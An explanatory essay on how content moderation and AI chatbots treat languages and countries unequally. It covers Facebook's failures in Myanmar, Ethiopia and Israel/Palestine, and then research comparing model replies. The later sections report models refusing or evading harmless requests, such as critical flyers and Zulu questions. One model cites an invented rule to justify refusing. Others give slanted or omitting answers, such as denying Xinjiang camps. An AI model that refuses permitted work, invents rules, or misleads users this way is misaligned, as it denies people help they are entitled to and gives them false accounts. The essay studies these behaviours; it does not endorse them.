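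The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew as the systems improved. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language, as expected for a language it reads poorly.

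*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, had similar results. Most models scored well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models did poorly in Tamil and Tagalog. When the researchers trained the models further on labeled hate speech from local social media, all of them produced fewer false positives. The lack of local training examples was evidently part of the problem, even for large language models.

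Test sentences are tidier than real posts, and a much larger share of them are hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided both problems by sampling 540,000 real tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The sample covered eight languages, and three trained native speakers labeled each tweet. On average, only 0.29% were hateful, an even smaller share than in the invented example.

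At that rate, no system could catch most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, caught a large share of the hate only by flagging even more harmless tweets. The researchers gave it no examples to learn from, and newer models may do better. Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. The amount of data does not explain everything, since performance was worse in English than in several other European languages.

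The study also suggests that bad software was not the main reason hate stayed on Twitter. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and a tweet's language did not noticeably affect whether it was removed. Twitter left up hate in English too, including open calls for mass violence. Hateful tweets are so rare that the researchers could have missed a modest difference between languages, and the eight languages they studied all have far more speakers than Quechua. But Twitter barely enforced its rule even in English, so a shortage of Tamil data can't explain all of its failures.

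The systems did better at choosing which tweets a person should check. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the software scored highest. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a platform on which reviewers start with the posts with the highest scores and most engagement. For English, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits.

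This argument is convincing for English and German but less so for Arabic. About 1,000 reviewers could have prevented most exposure to hate in German. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many, partly because it had more tweets and partly because the software was worse at ranking them. Weak software makes human review more expensive, so a platform that wants equal protection has to hire the most reviewers per post in the languages where its AI is worst. Twitter did the opposite. With the number of reviewers it reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

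## What went wrong in crises?

A hateful post that a platform misses may do little harm in peacetime, but during a war it can help armed men find someone. Gaps in language coverage therefore matter most in a crisis, when people also post far more than usual. Facebook's moderation failed badly in Myanmar up to 2018, in Ethiopia from 2020, and in Israel and Palestine in May 2021.

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, survivors and human rights groups also hold Facebook partly responsible for killings. That charge needs more evidence than one of poor moderation, because leaving up a death threat after four reports is a moderation failure whether or not anyone acts on the threat.

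### Myanmar

Activists in Myanmar repeatedly warned Facebook between 2012 and 2017 about hatred toward the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Some visited its California headquarters and told staff that Facebook risked contributing to a genocide. In July 2014, a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook.

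Around that time, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in its Dublin office. In April 2018 it had five for 18 million users, according to a book by the journalists Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel that Amnesty International cites. Two months later, Facebook told US senators that it had added "dozens more" Burmese reviewers over the previous two years. Both accounts can be true only if most of those reviewers arrived that spring, or if the journalists' count left out some contractors. Facebook has never disclosed how many Burmese reviewers it had in 2017, the year that matters most.

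One of Facebook's early efforts against hate speech may have helped spread it. Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech," by releasing stickers that people could post under hateful posts to promote peace. An activist in the campaign said that Facebook's ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people.

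Reporting a post didn't help much either. In June 2017, visiting Facebook staff told Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology hub in Myanmar, that the company took six hours on average to review a report. Rio laughed, and the hub then tested the system. Most reports took over 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. Many replies came within minutes of the 48-hour mark, which suggested to Rio that 48 hours was Facebook's internal target.

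Members of a United Nations fact-finding mission investigating abuses in Myanmar reported a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. People had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and several commenters called for the man's death. Facebook replied four times that the post didn't break its rules and didn't answer the mission's email, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018). The company removed the post weeks later, after a contact there intervened. Months afterward, the mission found at least 16 copies still online. By then the man had received death threats, and neighbors and taxi drivers had told him they had seen his photo.

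Facebook's written rules already banned hate speech. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) reports that people in Myanmar considered those rules mostly adequate but complained about enforcement. Facebook paid for the assessment, though BSR, a human rights consultancy for companies, kept editorial control.

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A year later, a UN mission concluded that prosecutors should investigate senior officers for genocide. Facebook admitted the same day that it had been "too slow to act," according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). That month it banned 20 people and organizations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

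Facebook also improved its detection. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, and by the second quarter of 2018 that share had risen to 52%. These percentages exclude hate speech that Facebook didn't remove. An internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, estimated that Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform.

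The evidence that moderation failed in Myanmar is overwhelming. It is much harder to tell how much Facebook contributed to the violence, and the UN mission's own statements on this vary. Time reported that in March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of the "determining role" of social media. In its August report, the mission used the weaker word "significant" and called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in the country. In its detailed findings, published in September, the mission called the connection between hate speech and real-world violence "more than circumstantial."

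BSR and Amnesty International disagree about Facebook's responsibility. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products, and it should help compensate the victims in the first two cases. BSR, whose assessment mostly concerned future risks, classified Facebook as merely linked to the harm because users wrote the posts. Amnesty International argues that Facebook contributed substantially because its software promoted inflammatory posts to keep people on the site.

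They disagree about whether the company or its users rank posts. The stickers support Amnesty International's view, since the activists who posted them didn't ask Facebook to promote the hate speech underneath. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) also criticizes BSR for avoiding the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

Even if Facebook contributed, nobody knows by how much. Amnesty International cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found that killings were 65% to 77% higher in villages that received a radio station's propaganda than in villages that didn't. A similar comparison would be difficult in Myanmar, where Facebook was available across the country and soldiers under a single command did most of the killing. Rio thinks that the violence of 2017 is hard to connect to individual posts, but that years of campaigning on Facebook helped create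 public support for the military. This seems the most defensible conclusion. If it is right, the generals are responsible for ordering the violence, and Facebook is responsible for helping them win public support for it.

### Ethiopia

War broke out in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region in November 2020. Almost a year earlier, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society. He also wanted local groups to have a way to report dangerous posts quickly, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

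Facebook designated Ethiopia an at-risk country only in 2021, after the war had begun. At the end of 2019, Ethiopia was outside the top two tiers of the company's list for protecting elections, so Facebook probably had no language experts there when the war began.

Ethiopians had few alternatives to Facebook for news of the war. Experts told the Oversight Board in 2021 that Ethiopian media carried little or no coverage of the areas where people were fighting. According to Gathimba, Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals could lower an engagement metric that mattered to its profits. Members of its trusted partner program, which gives local organizations a direct way to report posts, also complained that Facebook was complacent. One recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth," which is a reasonable answer to a dispute about history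 but not to a report that a post could get someone killed.

In October 2021, a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the Ethiopian government. Users called him a snake. Some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts only warned him. On November 3, three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

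His son, Abrham Meareg, says Facebook did nothing when he repeatedly asked it to remove the posts, which included photos of his father and the family's address, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). He sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The other plaintiffs are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who says false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

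Meta argued that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the case because the company isn't registered in Kenya. In April 2025 the High Court rejected this argument, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). The court relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed the case. Meta told the court that its contractor there, Sama, stopped the work three months later.

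Local reviewers make moderation better, but under this reasoning they can also make it easier to sue a company in the country where they work, so a cautious company may prefer to put them somewhere else.

The High Court sent the case to Kenya's chief justice to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). The plaintiffs have since asked to add new evidence. Meta opposes the request, and the court scheduled a hearing on it for November 12, 2026. The case was still at this preliminary stage almost four years after the plaintiffs filed it, and the 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed.

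The connection between posts and violence is more specific here than in Myanmar, since the posts named a man whom gunmen killed three weeks later. This does not prove that the posts caused his death. The plaintiffs might have to show that the killers saw the posts, and Meta could respond that many people in Bahir Dar already knew who the professor was and where he lived. The plaintiffs' central claim is that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted violent posts, which would be a different failure from being slow to remove them.

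### Israel and Palestine, May 2021

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem turned into two weeks of violence in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing Palestinians. The Oversight Board asked Meta to have an independent organization examine whether it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta commissioned BSR again. BSR reviewed internal data and individual cases, interviewed Meta's staff and affected people on all sides, and published its findings in September 2022.

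Meta anticipated trouble and on April 23 declared Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location," where it applies some stricter rules. But it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On the worst days, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number. Meta's staff said it had too few reviewers in either language to cope.

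BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, though not equally:

- **Arabic** had more over-enforcement per user. Software also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. Some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas stayed up all the same.
- **Hebrew** had more under-enforcement, largely because of the missing classifier and the departed staff. Meta also wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and restricted their accounts.

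An employee of a contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to Meta's blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade. The hashtag disappeared from search results. People were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on May 7. Users reported the block on May 11, and Meta explained the error the next day. BSR blamed a lack of oversight, since a contractor's employee could block a widely used word without approval from anyone at Meta.

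Other mistakes accumulated as strikes against users' accounts. When Meta removes a post, the author can receive a strike, and strikes can make an account harder to find or push its posts lower in people's feeds. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it made their posts less visible. If Meta reversed a removal on appeal, it also cancelled the strike. Users who didn't appeal still had their false strikes when BSR finished its review.

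Many Palestinians suspected that Meta was deliberately hiding their posts. Strikes could have reduced their audiences, but BSR found two other possible causes. An Instagram fault on May 5 and 6 affected reshared stories worldwide, and Meta had intentionally reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region to limit incitement. Someone whose video suddenly lost its audience couldn't have known which of these was the cause.

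On WhatsApp, Meta disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics when it acted against groups belonging to listed terrorist organizations. It restored the accounts once it learned of the mistake.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to equal treatment. It also found hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jews on Meta's platforms. Organizations that track antisemitism found clear violations that Meta had missed. BSR couldn't verify their data, and Meta had no figures of its own because it didn't record which group a hateful post targeted. In 2025, Meta decided not to start recording this, citing limited resources and other priorities.

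BSR could not say what the right removal rate would have been, because no one knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. Its data came from Meta and wasn't reliable enough to publish in detail. Meta said that its response to the recommendations was not an admission that BSR's findings were correct.

BSR did not estimate how much violence the posts caused. People it interviewed said that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to incite violence and coordinate attacks on Arabs, Jews and journalists. If they were right, WhatsApp had a more direct connection to violence than anyone has shown for a hateful post in a news feed. But WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so better classifiers on Facebook wouldn't have stopped them.

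### How the same rules gave unequal results

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, meaning deliberate unequal treatment. It did find several instances of unintentional bias, in which policies that looked neutral affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. The evidence of unequal effects is stronger than the evidence about intentions, because BSR depended on Meta for access to both staff and data.

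Part of the inequality came from the rule on dangerous organizations, which applied to users worldwide. Meta based the rule on official terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. For example, Hamas was a listed group that also governed Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praising its work in government.

If the party that runs the reed cutters' town council in the imaginary kingdom were on such a list, the reed cutters couldn't thank their council for repairing a bridge, while people in every other town could thank theirs. Meta also treated violations of this rule as more serious than hate speech or incitement to violence, so a mistaken removal under it carried a heavier penalty.

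Unequal tools added to the problem. Suppose people post 100,000 times in each of two languages, and 1,000 posts in each break the same rule. In the language with a classifier, the platform catches 70% of violations but wrongly removes 1% of allowed posts. In the other it relies on users' reports, catches 20% and wrongly removes 0.1%. (These figures are invented.)

| | With a classifier | Without a classifier |
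|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 700 | 200 |
| Violations left up | 300 | 800 |
| Allowed posts wrongly removed | 990 | 99 |

Speakers of the language with the classifier lose ten times as many harmless posts, but people attacked in the other language receive more than twice as much abuse. Many Palestinians may have had both problems in May 2021, because Meta overpoliced their Arabic posts and underpoliced posts in Hebrew, the language in which Israelis were most likely to threaten them.

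Strikes then widen the gap for people who post the most. Suppose two journalists each publish 50 harmless updates during the crisis, and the platform mistakenly removes posts at random, at a rate of 1% for one journalist and 0.1% for the other. The first has about a 40% chance of losing at least one post and getting a false strike, while the second has about a 5% chance.

Meta could have avoided some of these problems without changing its rules, by building a Hebrew classifier or by raising the confidence threshold its Arabic classifier had to meet before a post was removed.

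### Temporary rules and crisis teams

Platforms now have several measures for emergencies. Meta, for example, can designate a place a temporary high-risk location, where it restricts calls to bring weapons and enforces its ban on veiled threats more strictly. In May 2021, it designated Jerusalem early but was slower elsewhere. The violence escalated on May 10, Meta activated a dedicated crisis team on May 12, and it extended the designation to the rest of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on May 13.

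BSR approved of the crisis team and Meta's decision to prioritize imminent harm. But the stricter rules still depended on people who could read the posts. A veiled threat doesn't state the method of violence, so a reviewer needs context to recognize it. If a platform applies the rule more aggressively with the same overstretched reviewers, it will probably catch more threats but also remove more innocent remarks.

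Some emergency measures avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to interpret a post. Meta's limit on repeatedly reshared posts applied regardless of their content, so applying it required no knowledge of Arabic or Hebrew. But it could restrict eyewitness videos as well as false rumors, since both can spread through resharing.

Designating a country as at-risk can bring it more staff and better software, but these take time to put in place. Facebook typically needed about a year, so Ethiopia's designation in 2021 would have brought the full benefit only in 2022, the last year of the war. Facebook had over 60 staff working on Myanmar by October 2018 and planned to have 100 by the end of the year, but most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine had fled a year earlier.

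Meta has also tried to improvise less in emergencies. In 2022, after the Oversight Board recommended such a policy in 2021, it introduced a Crisis Policy Protocol, which gives staff criteria for declaring a crisis and a set of measures to choose from. But the Board later found that Meta had been too slow to use its crisis measures during the 2024 anti-immigrant riots in Britain, where language is very unlikely to have been the obstacle.

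There is less evidence on whether these measures reduced errors. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 items in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year. Moderation had increased, but the number could have risen because reviewers caught more hate speech, because people posted more of it, or because software removed more harmless posts. BSR (2022) found that Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement and recommended a team to track both over- and under-enforcement during a crisis. With such a team, Meta could have noticed within days that it was removing too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew.

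### Reporting channels for local groups

Trusted partners can tell a platform things its own staff don't know, such as a new slur or why a photo of a particular house is dangerous. Relying on them is also much cheaper than hiring experts in every country, which may be part of their appeal to companies.

Relying on local organizations for moderation can overburden them. In 2018, one person in Myanmar told BSR, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us." Local organizations wanted to advise Facebook but didn't have the money or staff to do its moderation. BSR recommended that Facebook fund groups that helped it enforce its rules.

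A direct channel is useful only if someone at the company acts on the reports. The UN mission got the "national traitor" post removed through a personal contact after the official channels failed. Ethiopian partners had an official channel and still complained that Facebook did too little. In 2022 BSR recommended more staff and resources for these channels, so that Meta could respond promptly even in a crisis.

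Meta reviewed the program at the end of 2023, then clarified what partners could use the channel for and gave them better reporting tools. Meta says these changes have already improved its response to urgent reports, but its account includes no response times. Partners in several countries could easily run a test like the one Rio's colleagues ran in Myanmar. They would record when they report a post and when Meta replies, then compare the delays between languages.

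### Routing Arabic by dialect

BSR suspected that Arabic posts had not always reached reviewers who understood the dialect. It listed this as a possible cause of wrongful removals and asked Meta to investigate further. It also thought Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they had been trained on the decisions of reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew posts were easier to review because Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in one country.

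In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes routing it to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta had concluded from an internal assessment that this routing would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. The system is also designed to adjust to sudden increases in posts.

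Facebook could have adopted this sensible remedy earlier, since it was already recommended in the internal documents that Haugen disclosed in 2021. The delay was probably partly because the task is difficult. Software has to recognize a dialect from a short post that may mix several, and a company needs enough reviewers for each dialect.

Meta "expects" the routing system to reduce errors, but its final update on BSR's recommendations, in December 2025, gave no error rates from before or after the launch. To test the system, Meta could have Palestinian reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions on Palestinian posts from both periods, including decisions to leave posts up. It should do the same for posts its software handles alone. Routing helps only posts that reach a human reviewer, and fewer will as Meta moves more reviews to AI.

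## Do AI models already behave differently by country and language?

BSR needed Meta's internal data to compare how the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew. Comparing an AI model's behavior is easier, because anyone can send it the same request about two countries, or in two languages, and read both replies. Researchers have done this on a large scale and found that models already respond differently by country and language.

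It is harder to say why. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write the wedding joke about the king. The refusal could depend on any of these:

- the subject's country, if the model would joke about the president of the neighboring republic but not about this king
- the prompt's language, if it would write the joke for someone who asked in English
- the user's location, if it refuses because the woman's internet address is in the kingdom
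- the developer's own country, if the company that built it answers to a government friendly with the king

A test can separate these causes only if it changes one and keeps the others the same.

### The country a request is about

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent ten models from six companies requests about ten jurisdictions, always in English and from an Australian internet address. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

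The Board used seven prompts. Two asked for criticism of a leader or institution, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing violence against the target and for an argument that such violence was justified. Each prompt had four targets per jurisdiction: a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government in general. The Board sent each version five times because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

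The Board defined refusal broadly, including flyers that praised their target and opinions that listed points on both sides without answering yes or no. It labeled the responses with a version of CoPE, the classifier that applies a written policy. The labels matched human reviewers' decisions on 97% of 390 test responses.

| Request | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
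|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violent satire or argument for violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap for flyers and limericks is statistically significant. The models gave opinions about these governments as readily as about the others, so they were not avoiding them altogether. They were more reluctant when the user wanted criticism to share with other people, and most refused flyers more often than limericks. Some replies mentioned the danger to protesters. That concern makes sense in Bangkok but much less in Brisbane, where people can legally hand out flyers criticizing the Saudi government. Withholding criticism from a user in Australia is closer to removing a post worldwide than to geo-blocking it.

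Restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the five that punish critics. Taiwan protects political speech well, so its laws don't explain the refusals. The models may have learned from their training text that Taiwan is a delicate subject, or their developers may have made them careful about disputes involving China, but the Board could not establish the cause. The anomaly was largest in Anthropic's two models, though figures for single models are less reliable than the averages. The report gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Flash, which in one place never refused to write a critical flyer or limerick, but in one table refused 25% of such requests about Taiwan.

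Models also cited rules that they did not apply evenly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. One refusal included the claim that the model could not criticize him "or any other specific political leader." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, the rules that models cited in this way did not exist. A social media user can look up the rule cited in a moderation notice, but a chatbot user who is given an invented rule may believe it, particularly if they never ask about a second leader.

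The opinions differed too. Models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. In 57% of the latter cases, the model's reasoning mentioned "risk," compared with 12% for permissive governments. Danger is a good reason to be careful, but protesters can still have a case, and a one-word "no" doesn't make that distinction. A few models that rarely refuse produced most of these answers, so the pattern may not apply to the others.

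The main finding is based on two prompts and ten jurisdictions that the Board chose itself. The restrictive jurisdictions have other things in common besides their laws, such as real danger for protesters, and the test cannot separate the effects of the laws from the effects of these other factors. The Board also tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' optional filters turned off, so consumer chatbots may behave differently. Meta made one of the models and funds the Board through an independent trust, but it had no role in the research.

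### The language of the prompt

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* at a security conference in February 2026. The study varied both the language and the user's location, and it covers over 700,000 replies from 15 models across 13 languages and 12 countries.

The researchers collected 1,118 sensitive statements and questions from news outlets, reports and conversations with people from the countries concerned. These covered politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects. The researchers wrote everything in English and translated it with DeepL, or with Google Translate for languages DeepL did not support, including Zulu. Twelve native speakers from their research group then checked the translations and made small corrections. The researchers gave the models each statement they tested in every language, so a difference between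 German and Zulu does not come from different questions. But a translated statement may not be equally sensitive everywhere, since a remark that is taboo in Iran could merely puzzle a reader in Brazil.

Lipphardt and colleagues counted open refusals separately from evasive answers, which they call soft moderation. Evasive answers include replies that change the subject, bury the information under disclaimers or mislead the user.

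| Prompt language | Open refusals | Evasive answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |

Zulu speakers received evasive answers far more often than German speakers did, but the gap in total restrictions is only six percentage points because German had the highest rate of open refusals of any language, about twice the rate in English. The form of the restriction still matters, since a German speaker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas a Zulu speaker who gets a vague answer may take it for everything the model knows. Across all languages, the median restricted reply was 398 characters long, compared with 906 for unrestricted replies.

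The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as evasive. When a model strongly disagreed with the statement that gay people are a burden to society, the researchers counted the reply as soft moderation because the model had declined to go along with the user, though most people would call it an answer. The researchers' own classifier labeled 54% of replies as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT labeled about 16%, and the published rates combine the three. The comparison between languages is more reliable than the rates themselves because the statements are the same in each language. It still depends on the classifiers being as accurate in Zulu as in German, which is doubtful given how classifiers have performed in low-resource languages.

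Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models were overcautious in Zulu because their training data contained little of it, and that harmless Zulu words might break into fragments that resemble forbidden ones. They link the open refusals in German to Germany's stricter content rules. The study did not test these explanations.

The models are also old. They include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have since replaced more than once. Newer models may have largely stopped refusing harmless questions in Zulu. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o openly refused 2% of the Zulu questions, compared with 0.44% across all languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But the test counted only replies that explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so it would have missed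 the evasive answers that were most common in Zulu.

### The user's location

Lipphardt and colleagues used VPNs to make their prompts appear to come from 12 countries. Russia had the highest share of restricted replies, at 33.0% compared with 29.8% on average, but the comparison is misleading because the OpenAI and Google models in the study were unavailable there. The Russian figure comes from DeepSeek, Grok 2 and the most restrictive model in the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, the least restrictive, counted toward the average for Germany but not for Russia. Russia's average could therefore be higher even if no model treated Russian users differently.

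A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave restricted replies to over 50% of prompts about German politics when they came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. This may be a real effect of location, but the researchers chose the example from the most heavily restricted topics, did not repeat the queries and randomly sampled up to half of the statements on each topic. When they ran Qwen 2.5 on their own computers and stated the user's location in the prompt, the location made no significant difference. If location matters, it may be mainly because of filters that a company places around its online service, but a test of one offline model is not enough to establish that.

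A VPN might therefore change the answer the woman in the kingdom gets from an online chatbot, but probably not the one she gets from a model on her own laptop. Location is the least understood of the four causes, though it is also the one a company would most naturally use to localize answers deliberately.

### The developer's own country

A Chinese, Russian or American company may face more pressure over its own country's politics than over another country's. Noels, Bied and colleagues examined this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). They gave 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They prompted each model in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported, and analyzed over 156,000 replies.

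Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, but some models refused far more often than others, especially about people from their own country:

| Model | Developer's country | Refusals about people born there | Refusals about people born elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Russia | 38.1% | 16.0% (United States) |
| DeepSeek | China | 5.8% | 0.8% (United States) |
| Gemini, with default filters | United States | 8.0% | 0.9% (China) |

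GigaChat also refused 33.5% of prompts in Russian but 7.5% in English, which suggests that its developer, Sberbank, was mainly concerned about readers in Russia. The American example shows that this pattern can occur without an authoritarian government. Google may have been trying to avoid mistakes about American politicians, whom its largest audience knows best. Several models did not show this pattern, so a developer's nationality alone does not predict how its model will behave.

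Noels and colleagues could sometimes tell which part of a system produced a refusal. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals repeated the same text in response to questions about many different people. A model composing each reply would vary the wording, so the text presumably came from a filter outside the model. Almost all of Gemini's refusals about Americans were error messages, which also indicates a filter. Refusals whose wording varies are more likely to come from the model's training, although some only meant that the model did not know the person.

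A model can also omit things without refusing. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out something, such as an alleged crime, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan never refused to describe a Chinese-born figure, but it left out the accusation for three of the only nine whose alleged crimes the other models mentioned. The method may exaggerate omissions by Chinese models, because Wenxiaoyan gave shorter answers overall and most of the models used to set the standard were Western. Still, counting only refusals would have missed these omissions entirely.

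When Lipphardt and colleagues asked Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that China had always protected its ethnic minorities and that Xinjiang had never had re-education camps. An answer like this is worse than a refusal because a user who knows nothing about Xinjiang would probably find it more convincing.

The Oversight Board found a similar slant in English. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China's leaders and institutions were favorable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. Only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkey were favorable. Every prompt was in English and came from Australia, so the user's language and location can't explain the slant. Noels and colleagues note that China requires generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values." A company can comply by training the model, filtering its output or both.

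Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online service with a copy of the model that they downloaded and ran themselves. On Chinese religion, the online service restricted 41% of its replies and the downloaded copy about 24%. The difference may come from filters in the online service, but the downloaded copy's restrictions would have to come from the model itself. Their paper contradicts itself on which version was more evasive overall, so this is weak evidence of how much restriction comes from the filters and how much from the model.

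### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this could happen with Chinese state media. The researchers gathered over 700,000 newspaper articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that an official study app had distributed, then looked for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

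About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mention particular leaders or party institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the text. A company that excluded every official Chinese site from its training data would therefore still include most of the propaganda.

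To see whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. In one example, the answer changed from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy after 64,000 scripted articles. State-controlled news that the party had not scripted had a weaker effect, and so did ordinary Chinese web text.

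Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the researchers could only look for signs of the same influence. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people compare them without knowing which was which. The reviewers judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese-language version's answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

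Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, such as Poland and Vietnam. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answer in the local language was more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ from the others in other ways. The experiment with Llama makes the explanation more plausible because the researchers controlled the training text.

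The problem persists in newer models. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, repeated the tests on current models and found that the less press freedom a country had, the more favorable the answers in its language tended to be (a correlation of -0.89). Every current model he tested was still more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favorable in both languages, which is consistent with a developer's home country influencing its model.

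When a model answers a question differently in two languages, the difference does not show which answer is right. English text about a government can be unfairly hostile, just as text from the country's newspapers can be too kind. Using the English answer in every language would remove the difference but could spread a different bias.

Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its phrases consistently and uses a language that few people outside the country write. The imaginary kingdom fits this description well if its palace newspaper praises the king's forty bridges every morning. A model could repeat the praise to the woman even if no ministry demanded it, so a published list of government requests would not reveal the influence. The government may not have intended it either, since Waight and colleagues think such effects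 have so far been mostly unintentional.

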